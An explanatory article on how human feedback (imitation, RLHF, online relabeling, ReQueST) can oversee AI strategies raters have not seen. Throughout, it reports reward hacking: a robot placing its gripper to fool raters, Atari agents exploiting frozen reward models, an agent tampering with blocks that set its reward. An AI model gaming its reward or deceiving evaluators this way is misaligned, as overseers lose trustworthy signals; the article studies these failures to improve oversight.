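# When human feedback covers only familiar behavior: how AI systems can be overseen on strategies people have not seen

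## How human feedback trains an AI, and which behaviors it leaves unlabeled

Human feedback is one of the main tools developers use to shape the behavior of AI systems, including chatbots, game-playing programs and robots. Its two common forms are demonstrations, in which a person does a task and the system learns to imitate them, and comparisons, in which a person judges which of two AI behaviors is better. Demonstrations cover what people already do, and comparisons usually cover the behavior of existing AI systems, which have often learned from human text themselves. So when a system in training finds a strategy that neither people nor earlier systems use, few human judgments apply to it, perhaps none. The strategy may be a valuable discovery or a harmful trick. How people can oversee such a system is an open problem in AI safety, and researchers disagree about the solution.

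Leading companies still collect both kinds of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs crowd workers do to improve the company's models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes experienced professionals creating data that represent real-world knowledge work. OpenAI also trained that model on synthetic data from its earlier models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the habits of one generation of systems can pass into the training data of the next.

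### Imitation

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an AI uses to choose its actions or words. For each situation, it gives every available action a probability. To build an imitator, developers collect demonstrations and adjust the network until it gives high probability to whatever the person did in each situation. If the demonstrators brake at an amber light seven times in ten, a well-trained imitator will brake about as often. The training doesn't take into account whether braking turned out better than driving on, so the imitator copies bad habits as accurately as good ones. It also gives little or no probability to a maneuver that no demonstrator tried.

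This roughly limits the method to the skill of the demonstrator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulties of learning from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from the demonstrations and then pursues it. Someone has to be able to give good demonstrations, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine. Plain copying has, if anything, less room to improve on the demonstrator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the limit to the requirement that the demonstrator already know how to do the task nearly as well as possible.

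### Comparisons and the reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a system that lets people train an AI by comparing examples of its behavior, which is easier than demonstrating the behavior themselves. The policy acts at random at first. The software shows a person pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or sets the pair aside as impossible to compare. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that would explain those choices. Reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely when high scores follow them, then trains the policy to earn the highest total predicted score it can. The next clips come from the policy's changed behavior.

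The reward model saves human time. A policy may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, which is too much for people to watch. Because the reward model scored the policy's behavior in place of a human rater, people in these experiments judged less than 1% of what the policy did.

To get from choices to scores, the method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In the notation of Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, simplified a little, it reads:

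P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of behavior a. If two behaviors have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 means that the rater prefers a about 73% of the time, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 4 about 98%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this formula as the common model of preference data.

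The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Each labeled pair shows how two behaviors compare, and many overlapping pairs place a range of behaviors on one scale. If a behavior never appeared in any pair, no comparison fixes its place on that scale. The reward model still scores it, because a neural network returns a number for any input, and the score depends on how the network generalizes from the behaviors that people did compare. The network may generalize well, but the comparisons alone cannot guarantee it.

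Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They first fine-tuned it by supervised learning, then had people rank its outputs, then used the rankings for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for making behavior likely when it is unlikely under a reference policy, generally the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

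### What comparisons can teach

Human feedback can teach an AI to do things people don't already do when it comes as comparisons, whereas demonstrations can teach roughly only what people already do. The best-known example is an AI that learned to do a backflip from human comparisons.

Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg. No person has a body like it, so demonstrating a backflip for it is hardly practical. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training it with human feedback instead. An evaluator looked at pairs of clips and picked whichever came closer to a backflip. After about 900 of these judgments, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. Writing a formula that rewards a backflip is possible but awkward. The researchers spent two hours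 on one, and it produced a less elegant flip.

At first the policy acted at random, so there was no backflip to label. The evaluator could presumably prefer clips with slight backward rotation. The reward model then scored that rotation more highly, the policy produced more of it, and the next clips came closer to a flip. Christiano and colleagues describe their target as tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Leike and colleagues make this an explicit assumption, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to judge as to give. Asking for an explanation along with the answer usually makes judging the easier task again.

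Human feedback is therefore limited by what the policy produces when sampled and by what raters can judge. Both limits appeared in the Atari experiments. In the racing game Enduro, a policy exploring at random has trouble passing other cars, and automatic labels based on the game's score helped it little. Human labels worked better because raters tended to reward any progress toward passing. They could teach the policy something it was not yet doing, but this worked because they could see intermediate steps. In Qbert, the problem seems to have been raters' ability to judge the clips. The policy never learned to beat the first level with human labels, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to rate.

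In some tasks, such as mathematical proof, an attempt either succeeds or fails, with no visible steps in between. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the most popular training methods have no explicit mechanism to promote novelty and are unlikely to generate a new and correct proof by chance. If the model never produces one, raters cannot reward it, even if they could recognize it.

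### Discovery or exploit

As Leike and colleagues observe at the start of their paper, designers want creative solutions like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game, but they do not want a system that scores well by exploiting a bug in the simulator where it trains. Both behaviors are unfamiliar, so their rarity in the data does not help tell them apart. In their view, that takes an understanding of what the user intends, and a reward model has only the judgments people have given so far. If those judgments include neither the brilliant move nor the exploit, the model's scores for both are extrapolations, and it could score the exploit high and the move low.

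This problem is a case of distribution shift, in which a model is used on inputs that differ from those it was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common source of error in RLHF, because the policy after reinforcement learning may produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

### Coverage, with a worked example

Coverage is how well the labeled data represent the behaviors that the trained policy actually produces. For a single behavior, a simple ratio measures it:

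(probability that the policy produces the behavior) / (probability of the behavior in the labeled data)

A ratio of 1 means the behavior is as common in the policy as in the data, and a ratio of 5,000 means it is 5,000 times as common. If the behavior has no chance of appearing in the data, the ratio is infinite.

To describe a whole policy with one number, Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a coverage coefficient:

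C = √(1 + χ²)

The symbol χ² stands for the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy's behavior departs from the labeled data. One can compute 1 + χ² by squaring the ratio above for each behavior and averaging over the labeled data. When the policy behaves exactly like the data, C is 1. As the two part ways C grows, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. Tang and colleagues prove that the average reward predicted for a policy differs from its true average reward by at most

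C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on the labeled data)

provided that C is finite. For a policy that does things with no chance of appearing in the data, the bound promises nothing.

Suppose a reward model scores behaviors from 0 to 1, and one strategy makes up 1 in 10,000 labeled behaviors. The strategy is a worthless exploit that should score 0, but the reward model gives it a 1. It scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the labeled data is then 0.0001, and anyone who tested it on a random sample of such data would probably call it excellent. But if the trained policy uses the exploit half the time, the reward model's average error on the policy's behavior is 0.5.

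The bound gives the same answer. The squared error averages 0.0001 over the labeled data, and its square root is 0.01. The ratio for the strategy is 0.5 / 0.0001, or 5,000. Squaring it and weighting it by the strategy's share of the data gives 5,000² × 0.0001 = 2,500. All other behaviors together add about 0.25. So C is the square root of 2,500.25, or about 50, and the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Bounds of this kind are often loose, but this one is nearly exact because the reward model's whole error is on the one strategy the policy has moved toward.

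Training can quite easily raise a strategy's frequency from one in 10,000 to one in two. Under the objective that Kim and colleagues write down for RLHF with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each behavior by e^(r/γ), where r is the behavior's reward and γ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy also uses the strategy once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it above everything else by some margin. The strategy will make up half of all behavior if e^(margin/γ) is about 10,000, which means a margin of about 9.2 times γ. With γ at 0.05, a margin of 0.46 is enough. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remark that when developers train the reward model first and the policy afterward,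 the reward model will typically be inaccurate away from its training data, "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

Collecting more labels by random sampling can still miss rare strategies. If a strategy has frequency p, the chance that n independent samples contain no example of it is (1 − p)^n. With 20,000 samples, a one-in-10,000 strategy would appear twice on average, but the chance of seeing none is about 13.5%. For a one-in-a-million strategy, it is about 98%. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 30,000 samples for the first strategy and about 3 million for the second, and a single example still provides only one noisy human judgment.

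### The discovery that never shows up

In the example above, the reward model overrates an exploit. It can also underrate a real discovery. If the rare strategy is worth 1 but the reward model gives it 0, the policy learns never to use it. The coverage coefficient of that policy is almost exactly 1, and the reward model makes no errors on what the policy does. An audit of the policy's behavior would find nothing wrong, because the loss appears only in comparison with a better policy that nobody has trained.

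Foster and colleagues use a version of coverage that does reflect this loss. They take the best achievable policy under the KL penalty, rather than the one training produced, and find the largest ratio between its probability for any response and the reference policy's. They explain informally that this is roughly how many responses one must draw from the reference policy before getting a high reward by chance. Suppose the reference policy produces the discovery once in 10,000 responses and the best policy would use it half the time. The largest ratio is then 5,000, and the discovery takes 10,000 draws on average to appear, so the two numbers agree in order of magnitude.

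Casper and colleagues write that when people keep labeling the policy's own output, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Raters therefore tend to see an overrated exploit eventually, because the policy keeps using it, but they may never see a good new strategy that the reward model underrates.

### Unlabeled and mislabeled behavior

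Human labels are also often wrong, which is a separate problem from missing labels and has different fixes. OpenAI reported an early case alongside the backflip. A robot meant to grasp objects instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters saw this behavior but misjudged it because of the camera angle. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let the raters estimate depth.

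Better coverage does little to help when raters approve of a worthless strategy, as a change to the worked example shows. If the strategy makes up half of the labeled data instead of 1 in 10,000, the raters approve of it every time, and the policy again uses it half the time, then C is 1, its best possible value, but the policy's average error is still 0.5. The reward model looks perfect when judged by its agreement with the raters, even though its root-mean-square error on the labeled data has risen to about 0.71. That error can't be calculated from the labels because it measures distance from the true reward, which Tang and colleagues note that preference labels do not typically reveal.

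Casper and colleagues' survey separates problems with human feedback from problems with the reward model. The feedback problems include raters who lack time or care, raters who cannot see the relevant facts, and tasks that are too hard to judge well even with plenty of time. In one experiment they cite, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The reward model can fail even when every label is correct, because many scoring rules can fit the same set of judgments but score other behavior differently.

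When nobody has labeled a behavior, the obvious first step is to have a competent rater judge it. If raters have misjudged the behavior, more ratings of the same kind only entrench the mistake, and it helps more to give raters a clearer view of the behavior, find a more expert judge, or use a check that does not depend on judgment. It can be hard to tell which problem is present, but fresh labels on the policy's current behavior offer a partial test. If the raters disagree with the reward model, its earlier training data probably did not cover that behavior. If they agree with it, the behavior may be fine, or the raters may be making the same mistake as before. Casper and colleagues warn that developers usually evaluate a reward model by human approval, which is also what they trained it on, so the training and the evaluation tend to fail together.

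## The view that people should keep labeling whatever the AI newly does

One view is that the gap comes from stale data. People compared examples of an earlier policy's behavior, training has since changed the policy, and nobody has asked people about the new behavior. On this view, developers should keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes offline RLHF, which has only the comparisons collected in advance, from online RLHF, in which developers can collect more during training. The argument for online feedback is that much of the trouble described above comes from working offline.

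### How the loop works

Online RLHF produced the backflip. In this method, developers sample the current policy's behavior, have people compare the samples, refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far, train the policy against that model for a while, and repeat.

Unless a single use is disastrous, an exploit does serious damage only by becoming common, and common behavior is easy to sample. In the worked example above, the trained policy used the exploit half the time, so the chance of ten fresh samples all missing it would be less than 1 in 1,000. Developers who relabel often would catch it sooner, since 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including the exploit once it reaches 1% of behavior.

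People label an exploit once the policy starts using it, so they don't have to guess it in advance. They label a good new strategy the same way, as long as the reward model scores it well enough for the policy to keep using it.

### Early evidence from Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared collecting preferences between clips throughout training with collecting them all at the start. A program supplied the preferences in these tests, choosing whichever clip earned more reward in the game. Reward models trained only on the early preferences did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. They attributed the poor results to the policy's shifting behavior, which meant that a reward model fitted to early play captured only part of the true reward.

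A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, using nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest. The agent began by imitating an expert's recorded play, then trained for 50 million steps against a reward model. A full run used 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, with 500 collected before this training began and the rest during it, at a decreasing rate. In most runs the labeler was again a program that knew the game's score.

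They then took the finished reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not score significantly better than online training had in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the frozen reward model and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed. One likely reason is that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

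Ibarz and colleagues argue that online training closes loopholes in the reward model because annotators can mark an exploit as bad once it makes up a significant part of the policy's behavior. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. In online runs, the score sometimes fell for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Such temporary failures are to be expected because the method corrects exploits after they appear.

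The frozen models were trained on a whole run's labels, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the failures very well. It is more likely that those labels covered one agent's behavior and the new agent behaved differently. This is good evidence for the stale-data view, though it comes from three games and a labeler that never misreads a clip.

### Curves of true reward against optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They defined its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked how the true reward changed.

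It rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the trained one. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and it is the quantity that a KL penalty charges for. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α governs the initial rise and β how strongly the curve bends back down. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, numbers chosen only for illustration, the true reward peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to the policy leaving the range of behavior on which the reward model trained. Fresh labels ought to help with exactly this.

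Their formula also gives a forecast for relabeling. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stretches and train a new reward model at the start of each. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, the final true reward rises by

β × d × log k

In the illustration, four rounds would raise the reward at d = 7.4 from zero to about 5.1, and eight would raise it to about 7.7. Relabeling does not reduce the losses that α reflects, which come from ordinary noise in the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the forecast must fail beyond some number of rounds.

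*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the curve itself, reporting that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses.

The forecast about relabeling has proved less accurate. Taken literally, it implies that ten rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would give ten times the gain of one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model and a larger reward model as the labeler. Relabeling helped a great deal. Pushing the policy far from its starting point drove the true reward below zero after one round, but the reward stayed positive at the same distance after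 four. For most methods, though, the gains shrank after the third round, and every design they tried still showed some over-optimization after the fourth.

Their results also show that the reward model is easier to repair than the policy. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimized. So a developer who runs the loop may have to throw away the policy that revealed the exploit and keep only the labels.

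### Would more labels at the start do as well?

Even a very large collection of comparisons may not spare developers from labeling new behavior. In the model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the improvement that M comparisons can support grows only as the square root of log M, however far the policy moves. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would multiply the achievable gain by only about 1.4. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fit this pattern closely. The proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs, so it doesn't limit what developers could gain by choosing pairs as training goes on, a case the paper leaves to future work.

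Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest recent evidence that online collection works better than offline collection in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, and updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. They project that 1 million online labels would match 1 billion offline ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

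Some of this gain came from choosing which pairs of responses to ask about, an idea that belongs to the next view, but online training with randomly chosen pairs also clearly beat the offline method. Earlier online methods improved for a time and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive number to each training signal. A reward model trained on real human feedback supplied the labels in place of human raters, and it also judged the final results. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn what its labeler prefers, but not whether a human labeler would have judged correctly.

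### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Online training both samples responses from the current policy and has people label them. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study only the sampling. In the methods they call online, the human comparisons stay fixed while the policy keeps generating new responses for a reward model to score.

They prove that DPO and this form of RLHF need different amounts of coverage, which they measure by the largest ratio between a response's probability under a policy and its probability under the reference policy that generated the labeled data. DPO needs a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. RLHF needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the relevant condition holds, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant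 times

(largest ratio) × (root-mean-square error of the reward on the labeled data)

The largest ratio for RLHF is never greater than the one for DPO, and it may be much smaller.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A half the time, response B half the time, and response C never. People have compared only A with B, so DPO's training objective depends only on how often the policy gives A relative to B. If the labels favor a three-to-one ratio, a policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% fits them perfectly. So does one that gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, even though nobody has judged C.

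RLHF rules out the second policy because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Those samples include C, which has a probability of 60% under the policy and zero under the reference, so the penalty is infinite and no bounded reward can offset it. DPO is derived from the same penalty but applies it only to the labeled responses, where C never appears. DPO treats γ × log(policy probability / reference probability) as a response's reward, where γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ at 0.1, the implied rewards for A and B are only about 0.09 lower in the second policy than in the first, so a small error is enough to cause the problem.

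Song and colleagues also tried a repair that adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own unlabeled samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49.

This complicates the case for constant relabeling, because part of the benefit of online training is available without asking people anything. But the penalty protects against C by keeping the policy away from it. If C is a valuable discovery, someone has to judge it before the policy can learn to use it.

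### When expert judgment is scarce

The loop needs people for as long as training continues, and for some tasks only a few experts can judge the results. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to use those experts' time more efficiently. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave written criticism and a score. A weaker grader, built from the same model as the one being trained, supplied the reward during training. The researchers repeatedly updated this grader with the stronger model's feedback on the latest work of the model being trained.

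They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them, and counted the resulting improvement as 100%. Training against the weak grader with no updates achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. The online methods did as follows:

| Task | How the grader learned from the expert | Share of the improvement | Expert judgments needed |
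|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | New grading instructions or examples | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on less data | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on more data | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | New grading instructions | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For research plans, new instructions worked no better than the original weak grader. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, but only the written criticism made the grader hard to exploit. When Ye and Benton gave a story grader just the expert's scores, with as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run, each update brought the grader back into line with the expert only briefly, and the policy over-optimized within 200 training steps. New labels therefore seem more useful when they include the reasons for the judgment.

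Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse. In the runs that changed only the grading instructions, they had the expert score 100 new samples at regular intervals and updated the grader if the scores had fallen significantly. They ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which is probably more consistent than a person would be.

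### Late labels and mistaken labels

Labeling a behavior after it happens does little harm in a game or a writing task, but an agent that can delete files or move money may do damage before anyone has judged what it did. Defenders can answer that labeling and training should happen in a simulator or a sandbox, and that people can approve risky actions before the agent takes them. Ibarz and colleagues mention earlier research in which human feedback blocked unsafe actions. These precautions work if the simulator resembles the real setting and people can tell which actions are risky, but both are in doubt when the strategy is unfamiliar. If the policy itself is damaged, developers can go back to an earlier version, as Wolf and colleagues did.

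Fresh labels can also be wrong, and an agent trained on them can learn the wrong behavior. Ibarz and colleagues ran some of their experiments with human annotators, who labeled new clips of the current policy's behavior about every six hours. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive.

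Defenders of continued labeling have a good answer to concerns about labeling errors when the errors are random. The annotators got 5% to 10% of their labels wrong, and errors at that rate did little harm in most of the games. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to flip about a third of their labels, the reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels were typically only slightly less effective than labels from a program.

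More labels don't average out a mistake that every rater makes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. The language-model studies by Wolf, Aouad, Asghari, Ye and their colleagues also leave it out, because each treats a model's judgment as correct. Together these studies make a strong case that relabeling helps when the labeler is right, but they provide almost no evidence about new strategies that people misunderstand. Asghari and colleagues suggest that AI could help raters with comparisons that are too hard for them, for example by offering a reason for a person to check.

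### Behavior that never comes up

Relabeling can't help with a strategy that the policy never tries. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on comparisons alone, without demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents made no progress even with all 6,800 labels. The labels were fresh and came from a program with access to the game score, but the agents rarely produced behavior worth preferring. Without demonstrations, extra labels made no difference in Hero either.

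Demonstrations helped the agents get started in all three games, but they too cover only familiar behavior. In Breakout, a player can score heavily by knocking a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball behind it, but the human demonstrator never did this. In some runs, the researchers added automatic labels that ranked the demonstrator's clips above the agent's early ones, and these labels lowered the score in Breakout.

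The best defense of this view is that online feedback often leads agents to outperform their teachers. In Enduro, the agents beat the demonstrator under every training setup, and some Breakout agents discovered the tunnel on their own. Once an agent has done this, labelers can reward the strategy and make it more common. But results in Breakout varied greatly from run to run, depending on whether the agent happened to find the tunnel.

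## The view that people should be asked about behaviors the AI has not yet shown

Another view is that people should be able to judge a behavior before a policy tries it. In active querying, developers look for behaviors on which the reward model is uncertain, or on which a mistake would be serious, and ask people about them before any agent acts on the model's scores. This addresses two weaknesses of relabeling: some strategies never come up, and some do harm before anyone labels them.

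*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit the people on its track unless the conductor diverts it to another. Suppose that in every case the conductor has labeled, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. Someone who always minimizes deaths and someone who refuses to sacrifice anyone by diverting the train would agree on all these cases, so more labels of this kind would not show which rule the conductor follows. One question about a train heading for several people, with a single person on the other track, would distinguish the two rules.

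### How ReQueST works

Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), asks people about imagined trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions.

1. Developers collect trajectories without asking anyone for feedback. In the original experiments, agents acting at random produced them.
2. They train a generative model on this data. One part learns which starting situations are likely, and another, the dynamics model, learns what each action leads to.
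3. A program uses the generative model to construct a trajectory worth asking about. It adjusts the imagined situations and actions little by little until the trajectory scores as high as possible on a query objective.
4. A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and the developers refit the reward model to all the labels so far. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
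5. Only then does an agent pursue the learned reward in the real environment. It uses the dynamics model to predict where different plans lead, and follows the plan with the highest predicted reward.

The reward model is an ensemble of several networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. Each network gives a probability for each label. The predicted reward is the average of the labels' rewards, weighted by these probabilities and averaged across the networks. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that the ensemble rates as 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

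### What to ask about

The ideal question is the one whose answer would most improve the final agent. Finding it is impractical, partly because nobody knows in advance where the agent will be used. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler objectives and construct one trajectory for each in every round.

| Look for | Maximize | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | J_u(τ) = average over steps of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) | Find steps on which the m networks disagree |
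| High predicted reward | J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(step) | Expose reward hacking |
| Low predicted reward | J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ) | Add examples of unsafe behavior |
| Novelty | J_n(τ) = average over labeled trajectories τ′ of d(τ, τ′) | Spread the questions out |

Here pᵢ stands for the label probabilities from network i, p̄ for their average and R̂ for the predicted reward. The KL divergence is zero when a network matches the average, so J_u is zero when all the networks agree. The program computes d by averaging −e^(−distance) over each pair of situations from the two trajectories. Identical situations count as −1 and very different ones as almost 0.

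Left to itself, this search can produce nonsense that no person could label. The program therefore maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model and λ sets how much realism counts. A trajectory 10,000 times less probable than another loses 9.2λ, or about 0.9 if λ is 0.1.

ReQueST's penalty differs from a KL penalty because it ignores how likely anyone is to choose a given action. The generative model's formula multiplies the probability of the starting situation by the probability of each outcome given the action taken. A bizarre plan therefore gets no extra penalty as long as every step has its usual consequences, whereas a KL penalty would penalize the bizarre choices themselves. In principle, then, ReQueST can ask about strategies that nobody uses.

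### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing video game, using a program instead of a human labeler. They compared it with two baselines that could ask only about behavior from the training environment. One baseline followed the current reward model, much as in the relabeling loop, and the other acted at random.

The navigation task shows the difference most clearly. An agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the upper right of a square map. In training it starts in the lower left corner and rarely gets near the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The two baselines recognized no unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

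ReQueST also caught a case of reward hacking before any agent acted on it. The first demonstrations included neutral positions on the way to the goal, which was up and to the right, and good positions inside it. The reward model extrapolated that positions beyond the goal in that direction would also be good. The first reward-maximizing queries were therefore in the upper right corner, and the simulated user's neutral labels corrected the error.

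These tests favored the method in one respect, because its generator had been given access to situations that the training environment did not supply. In the navigation task, the program could place an imagined agent anywhere on the map. For the digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, but the generative model had learned from all ten. When evaluated in the training environment, ReQueST's reward models for these two tasks did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. So the benefit came from asking about situations outside the training environment, and it depended on the generator's access to them.

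The objectives themselves made a smaller difference. A version that drew its questions at random from the same generator also learned the digits and the map, but more slowly, and it did significantly worse at car racing. In car racing, dropping the search for low predicted reward hurt most, because cars seldom left the road unless the program searched for such cases.

### Human feedback in a 3D world

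*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with human contractors. An agent with a first-person view had to eat three apples in an arena. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks set a standard agent's reward, so touching a block counted as tampering.

Twenty contractors, told to stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained the dynamics model on recordings of this exploration. Feedback on imagined trajectories took only 10 more hours. A contractor watched short generated videos and drew a curve for each, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the minimum when it was close to a hazard. The first 500 videos showed random actions. The next 200 showed trajectories optimized to maximize or minimize predicted reward, the only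 two query objectives the study used.

In the cliff-edge task, training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations than standard reinforcement learning. All of those violations were mistakes contractors made while exploring. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. It eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. In the red-block task, the standard agent mostly pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high, and only the ReQueST agent performed the task.

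Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a violation, retrained the dynamics model and collected new feedback. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is good evidence that people can teach an agent to avoid an accident that is not in its data, at least when the data include near misses.

Label quality was a harder problem. Apples shimmered in and out of the generated videos, and contractors had trouble judging distances consistently. To find and correct bad labels, the researchers repeatedly trained a small reward model and reviewed the curves it fitted worst. They also tried the simpler labels of the original study, but only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten. The reward model therefore had almost nothing to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

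Developers also hoped to check an agent before letting it act, but a reward model's error on held-out labels was a poor guide to the agent's performance. This was partly because the labeled videos did not represent the situations the agent later reached, which is the same coverage problem the method was designed to solve. The researchers ended up choosing the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena.

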